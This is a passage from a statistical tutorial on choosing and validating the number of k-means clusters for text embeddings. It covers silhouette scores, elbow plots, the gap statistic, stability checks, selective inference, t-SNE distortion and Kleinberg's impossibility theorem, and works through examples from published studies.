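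This is because $b(i)$ depends only on the nearest other cluster. Splitting a group into pairs reduces the distance between points in the same cluster, but it also turns the rest of each point's original group into a neighbouring cluster. In the example, the average $a$ falls from 2.3 to 1, while the average $b$ falls from 20 to 3.

Splitting a cluster also can't raise the silhouette value of any point outside it. An outside point's average distance to the whole cluster lies between its average distances to the two parts, so at least one part is as close as the whole was, or closer. The point's $b$ can therefore only stay the same or fall. When the lower group splits at k=3, the average value in the upper group drops from 0.883 to 0.873, though nothing in the upper group has changed. A finer grouping raises the overall score only if the points in the split cluster gain more in total than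 the points outside it lose.

The silhouette score can be higher for the finer division if the finer groups are far enough apart. With the pairs moved to 0 and 1, 6 and 7, 20 and 21, and 26 and 27, the score is 0.78 at k=2 and 0.83 at k=4. The score is highest at the level where the gaps between clusters are largest relative to the clusters' widths, which is not always the coarsest level. Data with nested groups may have more than one useful level.

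One way around this is to cluster the points within each cluster again. Running k-means on {0, 1, 3, 4} alone gives a silhouette score of 0.66 with two clusters and 0.29 with three, so the higher score now corresponds to the pairs {0, 1} and {3, 4}. The analyst still has to decide when to stop dividing.

### The silhouette plot

Rousseeuw presented the average silhouette score mainly as a summary of a plot, which shows much that the average can hide. The plot has a horizontal bar for each point, as long as the point's silhouette value. Bars are stacked from longest to shortest within each cluster, and the clusters sit one above another. A thick block of long bars represents a large, well-separated cluster, while a block that tapers to nothing represents a cluster with many points near a boundary.

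His main example used students' ratings of how different twelve countries were from one another. With two clusters, the average silhouette value was 0.28, and India, which the algorithm had grouped with the communist countries, had a value of −0.04. With three clusters, the average rose to 0.33, the highest for any number of clusters. One cluster held the Western countries and Egypt (average 0.34), another held the developing countries Brazil, India and Zaire (0.24), and the third held the communist countries (0.38). The cluster of developing countries was therefore the weakest. Egypt's value was close to zero, which suggests that it could as well have been grouped with them.

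The plot also helps when two values of k score almost equally well. Rousseeuw's second example was 75 points in a plane that form four visible groups. The average silhouette score was highest at k=4, at 0.74, and second highest at k=5, where the algorithm separated three points from one of the groups. Those three had long bars, and some researchers regard them as a real cluster. At k=6 the algorithm split another group in two, and both halves had short bars.

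Outliers are another reason to look at the plot. Rousseeuw considered seven identical points and one far away. With k=2, the seven each have a value of 1 and the outlier has 0, so the average is 0.88, the same as for the two groups of four above. In a collection of embeddings, a few empty or corrupted inputs could likewise produce a high score at k=2 that reflects little except the errors. You can spot this from the cluster sizes. Rousseeuw suggests setting the outlier aside and clustering the rest again.

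### What counts as a high score

By a common rule of thumb, an average silhouette score above 0.7 is strong evidence of structure, above 0.5 is reasonable evidence and above 0.25 is weak evidence. Rousseeuw's 1987 paper does not include these thresholds, and it warns against taking even a high average at face value. The three groups of countries in its example would count as weak by this rule, although they are easy to recognize.

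The bands are a poor guide to embeddings because distances in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal. If all distances are exactly equal, every silhouette value is zero. Consider two round groups whose coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and whose centres are a distance $D$ apart. In $d$ dimensions, the average squared distance is $2d$ within a group and $2d+D^2$ between the groups. When $d$ is large, nearly all distances are close to these averages, so

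$$s\approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{2d}{2d+D^2}}$$

If $D$ is 10, a boundary halfway between the groups would misplace fewer than one point in a million. The silhouette score is about 0.82 in two dimensions but only 0.03 in 768 dimensions. The separation is the same, and the extra 766 coordinates add only noise. The score would still be highest at k=2, so choosing the k with the highest score can give the right number of clusters even when the score is low enough to suggest that there are none.

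Scores this low are normal for text embeddings. In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) ran k-means on the embeddings that 27 models produced for 11 collections of documents. They tried six values of k from 3 to 100 and kept the best silhouette score for each set of embeddings. These best scores averaged 0.038 and the highest was 0.23, so none reached the "weak" band. A low score alone doesn't show whether a collection has no distinct groups or has groups that the score barely reflects.

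Reducing the embeddings to a few dimensions usually raises the silhouette score, because it removes much of the noise. This can be worth doing, but the score then measures separation in the reduced space, where the groups may look more separate than they are in the original space.

### Data with no clusters

The silhouette score is undefined for $k=1$ because computing $b(i)$ requires a second cluster. The procedure therefore always returns at least two clusters, even when the data have no groups.

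Points spread evenly along a line have no groups. K-means with k=2 cuts the line in half and gives a silhouette score of 0.63. With k=3 the score is 0.59, and it falls towards 0.52 as k increases. An analyst following the usual procedure of choosing the k with the highest score would therefore choose two clusters and, by the usual bands for interpreting silhouette scores, report reasonable evidence for them.

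A best k of 2 therefore needs more checking than other values. Das, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering of High-Dimensional Human Gene Score Data for Target Cell Classification*, reduced 769 measurements per gene by principal components and then applied four clustering methods. The data were gene scores, not embeddings, but the procedure was much the same. With all four methods, the best k was 2, both for the full set of genes and for a subset, with silhouette scores from 0.63 to 0.83. Das and colleagues take this as consistent evidence of a two-cluster structure. The lowest score is no better than the evenly spread line's. The higher ones could come from two real groups, but a small set of extreme genes would also produce them, as would a single long spread of values with more points at its ends. Agreement among the methods does not rule out these alternatives, since either one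 would affect all four.

A threshold on the score doesn't solve the problem, because the evenly spread line scores 0.63 with no groups, while two almost perfectly separate groups in 768 dimensions score 0.03. The score needs to be compared with the score for similarly shaped data without clusters, which is the idea behind the gap statistic.

### Two studies of embeddings

In *Representation Learning of Daily Movement Data Using Text Encoders*, Capstick, Cui and colleagues (2024) used data from motion sensors and sleep mats in the homes of 134 people with dementia. They divided each of 65,962 days into 72 periods of 20 minutes, wrote down the most frequent location in each, and passed the resulting string of words through a text embedding model. They also trained the model further on their own data (fine-tuning) to pull together days that came from the same person within 30 days of each other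 and push apart days from different people. They then standardized the coordinates of the embeddings from both versions of the model and ran k-means on each set with k from 2 to 10.

| k | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
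| 10 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

Capstick and colleagues correctly used the silhouette score to choose k=5 for the fine-tuned model, though the peak is not sharp, since every k from 4 to 10 scored within 0.06 of it. For the original model, the score would have led them to choose k=2. Both models embedded the same days, so the best k is a property of the embedding space rather than of the days.

The scores are higher after fine-tuning at least partly because the training taught the model to put each person's days close together. This should produce tighter clusters whether or not they correspond to kinds of day. With only five clusters for 134 people, each person cannot have their own cluster, but a cluster could still consist largely of days from homes with similar layouts. Comparing the clusters with the participants' identities would help to settle this.

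Capstick and colleagues then looked at eight random days from each of two clusters. One contained days with frequent activity in the bedroom and kitchen, and they concluded that it had no meaningful clinical utility. The other contained days with little recorded activity, which they suggest could mean that a sensor failed, the person was away, or the person was unwell and hardly moved. A nurse would respond very differently to each case, but the sensors record almost the same thing. The score of 0.57 shows that the clusters are well separated in the embedding space, but not that the separation matters to a nurse. Capstick and colleagues suggest bringing clinicians' knowledge into the clustering itself.

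Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract4D*, accept a much lower silhouette score of about 0.20. They collected more than 120,000 abstract paintings and described each one's form, colour, texture and composition by editing drafts from a language model. They then embedded the descriptions and ran k-means with k=30, which they chose "empirically to balance cluster interpretability and stability". They call the resulting separation moderate but meaningful.

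A silhouette score of 0.20 is too low to count as even weak evidence of clusters by the usual bands, but it is high for text embeddings like those of Rottach and colleagues, close to the best of their hundreds of scores. Neither comparison is very informative, because the descriptions all follow one scheme and probably repeat many phrases, which could itself create tight groups. Zhang and colleagues report the score only for k=30, so readers can't tell whether 10 or 100 clusters would have scored as well.

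Their other observations suggest that the embeddings are spread continuously. When they projected the embeddings into two dimensions, they saw no distinct groups, and the k-means clusters blended into one another. They write that the attributes of abstract art form overlapping continua. If so, the 30 clusters are regions of a continuous space. They can still be a practical way to browse 120,000 paintings, but "meaningful" then refers to how well people can interpret the regions, and the silhouette score is not evidence of that.

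### Unequal, overlapping and curved groups

Even when the data have distinct groups, the silhouette score can peak at the wrong k. Unequal group sizes are a common cause, because the score is an average over all points, so a large group can outweigh several small ones.

Suppose there are three groups, A, B and C, and points in the same group are 1 apart. Points in A are 1.5 from points in B and 1.7 from points in C, and points in B are 1.5 from points in C. If the groups are the same size, the correct three clusters score 0.33, and merging B with C lowers the score to 0.27. If A instead contains 80% of the points and B and C 10% each, the three clusters still score 0.33, but merging B with C raises the score to 0.34. The merger lowers the scores of points in B and C, but it increases the average distance from A to the nearest other cluster from 1.5 to 1.6, which slightly raises the scores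 of the 80% of points in A.

Averaging silhouette scores within each cluster, then across clusters, gives small clusters the same weight as large ones. In this example, it makes k=3 the better choice again, with a score of 0.33 against 0.30. Few published studies do this. The drawback is that a tiny accidental cluster also counts as much as a large one.

Teng and colleagues tested the effect of group size in simulated networks with a known number of groups. Each network had 240 or 600 nodes in three or eight groups, with links more likely inside a group than between groups. They clustered each network with k from 2 to 20, chose the k with the highest silhouette score, and repeated this 200 times for each setting. With 600 nodes, three equal groups and links clearly more likely inside groups than between them, this gave the correct k every time. When one group held 80% of the nodes, there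 were many settings in which it never did. With eight groups, one of them holding 65% of the nodes, no setting gave the correct k in more than 1% of runs. The usual error was to merge the small groups.

Weak separation had a similar effect even when the groups were equal. The networks had 240 nodes in three groups, and two nodes in the same group had a 40% chance of being linked. When nodes in different groups had a 15% chance of being linked, the score gave the correct k in every run. At 20% it gave the correct k in 89% of runs, and at 25% in only 11%.

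The exact percentages do not carry over to embeddings. In these networks, two nodes are either linked or not, so there are only two possible distances, whereas embeddings have a graded distance between every pair. Small sparse networks also broke up into isolated nodes, which made the score peak at too high a k. The closest case in Teng and colleagues' study is a set of networks in which every pair of nodes has a link of varying strength. There, unequal group sizes did no harm as long as links within groups were always stronger than links between them. When the two ranges of strength overlapped moderately, the score still worked for equal groups but often merged the small ones if sizes were unequal. With heavy overlap, it became unreliable even for equal groups, at least in small networks, where it was right 58% of the time.

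Unequal sizes are probably most harmful in embeddings when the groups also overlap. The two problems often occur together. Topics in a document collection tend to vary widely in size, and the low scores that Rottach and colleagues found mean that distances within and between clusters are nearly the same.

The silhouette score can select the correct number of clusters even when the clusters don't match the true groups. In one setting with groups of unequal size, Teng and colleagues found that the score gave the correct k in 71% of runs, but the median adjusted Rand index against the true groups was only 0.29. The algorithm had kept three clusters but moved nodes from the edges of the small groups into the large one.

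Curved groups cause a different error. Teng and colleagues placed 600 points on three nested rings, and the score was highest with 15 clusters, which cut the rings into pieces. This test used ordinary distances between points in a plane, so it applies directly to any embeddings that form such shapes. The correct grouping scores badly because points on opposite sides of a ring are far apart. If a ring of radius 3 surrounds one of radius 1, a point on the outer ring is on average 3.8 from the rest of its own ring but only 3.1 from the inner one. Its silhouette value is therefore −0.19, even though it is in the correct cluster. K-means has the same weakness and would also cut up the rings, so using it with silhouette scores will not reveal the error.

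### Scoring labels instead of clusters

Some researchers apply the same formula to existing labels, such as document topics, instead of k-means clusters. They treat each label as a cluster and report the silhouette score as a measure of how well an embedding separates these groups. They may then compare the scores of several models.

Rautenstrauch and Ohler, in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, examined this practice in biology. When laboratories measure the same types of cell, their results differ for technical reasons. Integration methods are meant to produce a single embedding in which cells of the same type lie together, whichever laboratory they came from. To evaluate these methods, researchers compute silhouette scores with the cell types as clusters, then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5.

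Labelled groups can have shapes that k-means would never produce, such as two separate clumps with the same label. Rautenstrauch and Ohler drew three very different layouts that all had a rescaled score of 0.65, or 0.30 on the usual scale. In one, the two cell types were merely similar. In another, large differences between laboratories had distorted the groups. They also drew three layouts that were equally good biologically but scored 0.77, 0.86 and 0.93, because some groups were rounder or further apart than others. In one test on real data, the score was almost the same before integration and after poor integration.

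Other researchers treat each laboratory as a cluster and take silhouette scores near zero to mean that the laboratories' cells have mixed well. But $b(i)$ measures distance only to the nearest other cluster. If four laboratories form two overlapping pairs, every point scores near zero even when the pairs are far apart. In a simulated case of this kind, the mixing measure based on these scores was a near-perfect 0.98, the same as when all four laboratories had mixed.

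The problem lies with this use of the score, not with its original purpose of comparing values of k for one embedding. A set of labels may score low only because the labelled groups are long or in several parts, even if a simple classifier could still tell them apart. When comparing embeddings, Rautenstrauch and Ohler got better results by clustering each one and measuring how well the clusters agreed with the labels. Their warning also applies to the two versions of the daily-movement model. The rise from 0.42 to 0.57 shows that the fine-tuned groups are more compact relative to the distances between them, but not that they are more useful.

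### The elbow method

The main alternative in practice is the elbow method, in which the analyst plots the k-means error against k and looks for a bend where adding clusters stops reducing the error by much. For the eight points, the error is 820 with one cluster, then 20, 11, 2 and 1.5 for two to five clusters. The plot drops steeply to k=2 and looks flat afterwards, so the elbow is at 2. On a logarithmic scale, the drop from 11 to 2 also stands out, and k=4 looks like a good choice. The position of the elbow can therefore depend on the scale of the axes.

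The error curve also bends when the data has no groups. For points spread evenly along a line, the error is proportional to $1/k^2$, so it falls to 25% of its one-cluster value with two clusters, 11% with three and 6% with four. Most people would see an elbow at 2 or 3. The plot does include k=1, but the elbow method has no rule for choosing it.

There is no agreed way to locate the bend in an elbow plot. *Ensemble Method for Cluster Number Determination and Algorithm Selection in Unsupervised Learning* (2021) lists several automatic rules, based on the curvature of the line, on fitting straight lines to it, or on a geometric construction with a triangle. It also reports that the choice of algorithm and settings had a very large effect on the predicted number of clusters. *Clustering methods and Bayesian inference for the analysis of the evolution* (2020) applies both the elbow plot and the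 silhouette score to clinical data on immune disorders. The elbow plot was consistent with 3, 4 or 5 clusters, while the silhouette score was highest at 4, with 3 only slightly behind.

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that people should abandon the elbow method because it "severely lacks theoretic support", and that reviewers should reject conclusions drawn from it. This seems right for any claim about how many groups the data contain. The silhouette score is better in that it has a definite maximum, which two analysts with the same groupings will agree on. Schubert also makes the more basic point that searching for the best k makes no sense if k-means does not suit the problem, and that users should focus more on preparing the data. If one coordinate dominates the distances, both methods will return a number of clusters for that coordinate.

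### Choosing k by purpose

In many projects, the right number of clusters depends more on how they will be used than on how many natural groups the data contains. Someone who wants an overview of a collection needs clusters specific enough to describe and few enough to read. Reading 20 inputs from each of 30 clusters means reading 600, which one person can do in a day or so, but 300 clusters would mean reading 6,000. A company assigning messages to six teams may want close to six clusters. A search for rare kinds of input may need hundreds, and an analysis of a chatbot's conversations can use thousands.

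The minimum useful cluster size limits the number of clusters, k. If the analyst wants at least 50 inputs in each cluster and has 10,000 in total, k cannot be above 200, and in practice it has to be well below that because clusters vary in size. The minimum size depends on how the analyst will use the clusters. A description based on five inputs may not apply to others, and a comparison with external labels needs enough inputs to give reliable percentages.

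The number of clusters, k, may be too low if the inputs in a cluster have nothing in common that a reader can put into words, and too high if two clusters would get the same name. These judgements are subjective, and people are good at finding common themes in almost any set of texts, so it helps to have more than one reader and to hide the silhouette scores from them.

The silhouette score can still help choose k within the range that suits the purpose. If anything from 20 to 40 clusters would do, a clear peak at 27 is a reason to prefer 27, and a flat curve means the choice makes little difference to how well the clusters are separated. The score should carry less weight when k is large. The BERT study that used 1,000 clusters per layer found it unreliable for choosing k, and stability across repeated runs may be a better guide.

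An analyst who chooses k to suit a purpose should say so and give the scores for the other values. Using 30 clusters because that is how many the analyst could read is reasonable, but it does not support the claim that the collection contains 30 kinds of thing. Repeating the analysis at about half and twice the chosen k is also useful. A group that appears at all three values, perhaps split into several parts at the largest, depends less on the choice of k than a group that appears at only one.

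## Checking that the clusters are not artefacts

K-means returns k clusters for any data. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, generated 100 points from a single round normal distribution in the plane and ran k-means with k=3. It returned three clusters with clearly different centroids. Reading the inputs in each cluster will not reliably reveal that such a split is artificial, because inputs from opposite sides of a single cloud of points do differ, and a reader can often name the difference. The analyst needs separate evidence that the cluster boundaries follow gaps in the data.

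### Comparing with null data

Null data are artificial points that have no clusters but otherwise resemble the embeddings. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Generate as many null points as there are embeddings, with the same overall spread.
2. Cluster them exactly as before, with the same scaling, k and number of starts.
3. Compute the silhouette score, or whatever score the analyst used for the embeddings.
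4. Repeat with about 100 null sets and count how many score at least as high as the embeddings.

A simple null is a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings. For the two almost perfectly separate groups in 768 dimensions, whose silhouette score is only about 0.031, this null is a single cloud about five times as long in one direction as in the others. K-means with k=2 cuts the cloud across the middle, which gives a score of about 0.021. With 10,000 points, the scores of null datasets differ by well under 0.001, so 0.031 is strong evidence against a single normal cloud. By contrast, the score of 0.63 for points spread evenly along a line is no higher than that of null data spread evenly over the same range.

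Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*, turned this kind of comparison into a rule for choosing k. The gap statistic is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathbb{E}^*[\log W_k]-\log W_k$$

where $W_k$ is the k-means error with k clusters and $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over the null sets. It is large when k clusters fit the real data much better than they fit the null data. The rule selects the smallest k for which

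$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ge \mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$$

Here $s_k$ is the standard deviation of $\log W_k$ across the $B$ null sets, multiplied by $\sqrt{1+1/B}$. Unlike the silhouette score, the gap statistic is defined for $k=1$, so the rule can select $k=1$, which indicates that there are no clusters.

Suppose many points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and equally many between 9 and 10. The null data are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

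| k | Error per point, real data | Error per point, null data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.33 | 8.33 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 2.08 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.93 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.52 | 3.22 |

The rule selects k=2. The gap rises back to 3.22 at k=4 because halving an evenly filled interval divides its error by four in both the real and the null data, so choosing the highest gap would not decide between k=2 and k=4. If the real data were also spread evenly between 0 and 10, the gap would be about zero for every k, and the rule would select k=1.

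In simulations by Tibshirani and colleagues, the gap statistic usually did better than earlier methods. Their formula squares the distances between points, but the standard function in the language R adds up plain distances by default, according to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*. The function has five rules for choosing the number of clusters. On eight made-up gap values in the manual, these rules select 3, 5 or 6 clusters, so a report that uses the gap statistic should name the rule.

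### How the choice of null changes the answer

The usual null for the gap statistic is a box filled evenly with points. The R function can align the box with the original coordinates or with the principal components. If the data are spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, a box aligned with the coordinates is the whole square. Splitting the square with k-means reduces the within-cluster spread proportionally less than splitting the line does, so the gap is 0 at k=1, 0.92 at k=2 and 1.39 at k=4, and keeps growing as if the line had more and more clusters. A box aligned with the principal components is just the line itself, so the gap stays at zero and the rule correctly selects k=1.

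The aligned box also works for a normal cloud. R Documentation includes an example with 256 points from a three-dimensional normal distribution, where the best answer is one cluster. But the aligned box fails for curved data. Points around a single ring fill only a thin part of any box, so the gap again grows with k even though the ring has no breaks.

The same difficulty arises when embeddings occupy only part of the space. Embeddings rescaled to length 1, for example, all lie on the surface of a sphere, so the null points should be rescaled in the same way. Scoring better than a null shows only that the data differ from that null, which could be because they follow a curve or include a few extreme values rather than because they form groups. It is worth trying at least two nulls, such as a normal distribution and an aligned box, and reporting all the results.

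### Repeating the clustering

Another check is to cluster again and see whether the same groups appear. Rerunning k-means on the same points with different random seeds shows whether the grouping depends on the seed. Changing the data is a harder test. The analyst splits the inputs randomly into halves, clusters each half, uses each set of centroids to assign all the inputs, and compares the two groupings by the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The analyst then repeats this with about 20 different splits and averages the ARI.

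A round cloud of points usually fails the split-half test because no direction in it is special, so with k=2 the algorithm cuts each half of the data in a different direction. Two such cuts have an average ARI of about 0.33 in two dimensions and close to zero in hundreds of dimensions.

Clusters can be stable even when the data has no separate groups. If the points lie evenly between 0 and 10, k-means with k=2 puts the boundary near 5 for every seed and every large sample. The ARI between runs is close to 1, yet no gap separates the inputs at 4.9 from those at 5.1. The same can happen in a long cloud of points, because k-means consistently splits it across its longest direction. Many embedding spaces have a few directions with far more variance than the rest, so high stability alone is weak evidence of groups.

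To check whether two neighbouring clusters are separated by a gap or are parts of one continuous group that the algorithm has divided, the analyst can project their points onto the line between their centroids and draw a histogram. A dip near the boundary suggests a gap. K-means can produce a slight dip in high-dimensional data even when there is no gap, so the analyst should repeat this step on the null data. Two normal groups of equal size and spread produce a dip only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so the absence of a dip does not rule out distinct groups that overlap heavily.

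Low stability doesn't rule out clear groups either, since it can result from choosing the wrong k. For the points 0, 1, 3, 4, 20, 21, 23 and 24, k-means with k=3 can split either the lower four or the upper four with the same error, and the two resulting groupings have an ARI of only 0.30. With k=2 or k=4, there is a single best grouping.

### A study with repeated starts

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) checked stability in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. In each run, three copies of a language model exchanged messages for 1,000 rounds with no set task. Kong and colleagues did three runs with each of five models. They treated each block of ten rounds as one text and embedded it with a model from OpenAI, which gave 300 embeddings per language model. They then ran spherical k-means on each language model's embeddings, with k from 2 to 10 and 30 starts for each k.

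Their method for choosing k is worth copying. They treated silhouette scores within 0.005 of the highest as ties, rejected groupings with very small clusters, used the ARI to check how well the clusterings from different starts agreed, and took the smallest k that remained. They looked for words that distinguished the clusters only after fixing the assignments, so the words could not influence k. This removes the temptation to keep trying values of k until the clusters sound interesting.

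For Microsoft's Phi-4, this gave two clusters that both appeared in all three conversations. One had words such as "clarify", "context" and "guidance", and the other had "feedback", "learning" and "implement". Across the five models, though, the clusters mostly reflected which conversation a text came from. Kong and colleagues measured this by adjusted mutual information, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. Agreement with the conversation ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, so for at least one model the clusters matched the three conversations exactly. Agreement with the stage of the conversation never exceeded 0.14.

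The 30 starts all used the same 300 embeddings, so their agreement does not show that new conversations would produce the same clusters. The texts also came from only three conversations, and neighbouring texts continue each other, so the sample is closer to three independent observations than to 300. Repeating the clustering with one conversation left out each time would be a better test. Similarly, with passages from books or messages from users, the analyst should resample whole books or users. The centroids were on average only 0.16 apart in cosine distance, and Kong and colleagues call the clusters a discrete description of a continuous space.

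### Why ordinary significance tests fail

An ordinary test for a difference in means is not valid for two clusters found in the same data. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups had the same true mean. This calculation assumes that the groups were defined without looking at the data, but clustering uses the data to define them.

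When k-means with k=2 clusters 100 points from a single standard normal distribution, it splits them near zero, so the two clusters have means of about −0.8 and 0.8. An ordinary t-test comparing the two means gives a p-value below $10^{-20}$. Any sample from this distribution would give a similar result, because the algorithm puts the low values in one cluster and the high values in the other.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same problem in real data. They took gene measurements from 600 memory T cells, all of one type as far as anyone knows, and used Ward's method to divide the cells into three clusters. The ordinary p-value was below $10^{-307}$ for every pair of clusters.

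Holding out part of the data does not solve this problem. Suppose the analyst clusters one half of the points, assigns the other half to those clusters, and runs the test only on the second half. In the example with 100 points, held-out points below zero still go to the low cluster and those above zero to the high one, so the means again differ by about 1.6. Simulations by Gao and colleagues and by Chen and Witten confirmed that the p-values remain far too small. Held-out data do help when the test compares the clusters on information that was not used to assign the points, such as who wrote each text.

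### Selective inference

Selective inference corrects the p-value for the fact that the clustering chose the groups. Gao and colleagues worked this out for hierarchical clustering, and Chen and Witten extended it to k-means. Let $d$ be the observed distance between two centroids and $\phi$ the distance that random noise would produce if the true means were equal. The corrected p-value is

$$p=\Pr(\phi\ge d \mid \phi\in S)$$

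where $S$ is the set of distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. To find $S$, imagine sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centroids, with every other point fixed, and clustering again at each position. The k-means version also requires every intermediate step of the algorithm to come out the same, which makes $S$ much easier to compute.

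In one of Chen and Witten's examples, with 30 points in a plane, the distance $d$ between the centroids is 4.37 and $S$ contains every distance above 3.59. If each cluster has ten points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary p-value is about $2\times10^{-21}$ and the corrected one is about $2\times10^{-7}$, so the difference is still significant after correction. If the centroids were only 3.65 apart, the ordinary p-value would still be about $3\times10^{-15}$, but the corrected one would be 0.34, because 3.65 is barely above the minimum distance at which k-means finds these clusters.

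The correction gives sensible results on the T cells, where the three p-values become 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When Gao and colleagues mixed three real cell types, the corrected p-values ranged from $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-82}$. However, the test can miss real differences, so a large corrected p-value is not evidence that two clusters belong together. In their penguin data, three pairs of clusters contained different species and looked clearly separate, yet had p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. The distances between these clusters were close to the lower edge of $S$.

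Other researchers have adapted the method. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) tests one measurement at a time, which suits genes better than the coordinates of an embedding. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) introduces three further methods. It also describes an earlier method that makes data splitting valid, given enough observations, by correcting the test on the held-out half.

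Selective inference is hard to apply to embeddings. The basic test assumes that each point is a true position plus normally distributed noise, and that this noise is independent between points and has the same known variance in every direction. If the directions have different variances or are correlated, the analyst must know or estimate the covariance and whiten the data. It is also unclear what the noise would be, since a network in ordinary use gives the same input the same embedding every time.

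The test also compares only the clusters' means, so a small p-value does not show that there is a gap between them. Chen and Witten divided 1,500 images of the handwritten digit 0 into six clusters. Most corrected p-values were modest, but a few were small, mostly for pairs of clusters whose average images looked quite different. Those differences may well be real, since people write zeros in different ways, but they could equally come from a continuous range of styles. For most work on embeddings, comparison with null data is easier to carry out and interpret. The main lesson from this research is that an ordinary p-value for the distance between two clusters should not be reported as evidence that they are distinct.

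### Judging clusters from a two-dimensional map

Many papers support their clusters with a two-dimensional plot in which the embeddings form separate groups. These plots are usually made with t-SNE, which places each point close to its neighbours in the original space. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that you cannot tell from such a plot how well separated the original clusters were.

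The reason lies in how t-SNE measures closeness. It gives point $j$ a weight as a neighbour of point $i$:

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{l\neq i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_l\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, so the weights do not change. A large constant makes all the distances nearly equal, which brings the silhouette score close to zero. The possible maps remain identical.

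Bergam and colleagues show that for any data set and any grouping with at least two points per cluster, another data set has exactly the same t-SNE maps but, say, a hundredth of the silhouette score. A map with two perfectly tight islands can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. They also prove that two data sets with almost the same distances can have completely different maps. They took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances by no more than 1%, and got a range of very different maps.

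Islands on a t-SNE map can still be real clusters. Noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which makes silhouette scores low for embeddings. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE map, so it can show real groups even when their silhouette scores are very low. Earlier work had also proved that round clusters appear as clusters on the map if they are sufficiently well separated. But a wide gap between clusters and a tiny difference in distance can look the same on the map.

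T-SNE can also hide structure. Bergam and colleagues embedded 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics and added 220 points chosen to be close neighbours of many articles. The added points halved the silhouette score of the topics on the map. T-SNE can hide outliers too, because it cannot place one point extremely far from all the others. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while a plot of principal components kept most of them separate. Bergam and colleagues found several of the same problems with UMAP, a popular alternative, though not always to the same degree.

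A t-SNE map is still a convenient way to browse a collection and find groups to investigate. The clusters and their scores should be computed from the original embeddings, because k-means run on the map's coordinates may pick up separation that t-SNE created. Colouring the map by cluster is a weak check, because the map and the clustering both start from the same distances. Mapping null data with the same settings gives a better idea of which groups to take seriously.

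### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Even without noise or sampling error, there may be no single correct grouping to find. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any rule that takes the distances between points and returns a grouping, and set out three conditions that seem reasonable:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged.
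- Richness: for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: if distances within the clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the grouping does not change.

No clustering rule can satisfy richness, consistency and scale invariance together. The proof uses nested groups, such as pairs of points within larger groups. By richness, some set of distances makes the rule return the pairs, and another makes it return the larger groups. If the distances within pairs are tiny, those between pairs in the same group are moderate, and those between groups are huge, then by consistency the rule must return the larger groups. Multiplying every distance by a large enough number makes the moderate distances long while those within pairs stay short, so by consistency the rule must now return the pairs. This contradicts scale invariance,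 which requires the answer to stay the same when every distance is multiplied by the same number.

For any two of the conditions, there is a rule that satisfies both. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, which repeatedly joins the closest points and gives different results depending on when it stops.

| Single linkage stops | Scale invariance | Richness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| When k clusters remain | Yes | No | Yes |
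| At a fixed distance | No | Yes | Yes |
| At a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Yes | Yes | No |

K-means with a fixed k satisfies only scale invariance. It always returns k clusters, so it violates richness, and Kleinberg proves that it also violates consistency when there are enough points.

Choosing k by silhouette score also violates consistency. For the points 0, 1, 3, 4, 20, 21, 23 and 24, the score is highest for two clusters. If the points move to 0, 0.01, 2, 2.01, 30, 30.01, 32 and 32.01, every distance within those two clusters shrinks and every distance between them grows, but the score is now higher for four clusters (0.995) than for two (0.96). The new choice seems reasonable, because the pairs have become much more distinct. Kleinberg considers weaker versions of consistency for this reason. A rule can satisfy all the conditions if such a change in distances is allowed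 to either split clusters or merge them.

The theorem means that an analyst has to give up one of the three properties, but this does not make clustering arbitrary, because the purpose of the analysis usually determines which one. Someone who needs 30 groups to read can give up richness by fixing k. Someone looking for near-duplicate texts can give up scale invariance, because a particular distance means "almost the same" for that embedding model, though the threshold will not carry over to another model. Someone exploring a collection for groups at an unknown level of detail should give up strict consistency, because they would want to find tighter subgroups.

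## Naming clusters from representative inputs

K-means gives each cluster only a number, so someone has to read the inputs to name it. A cluster may have thousands of members, but a reader sees perhaps 20, so the name depends a good deal on which 20 they see and needs testing afterwards.

### Which inputs to read

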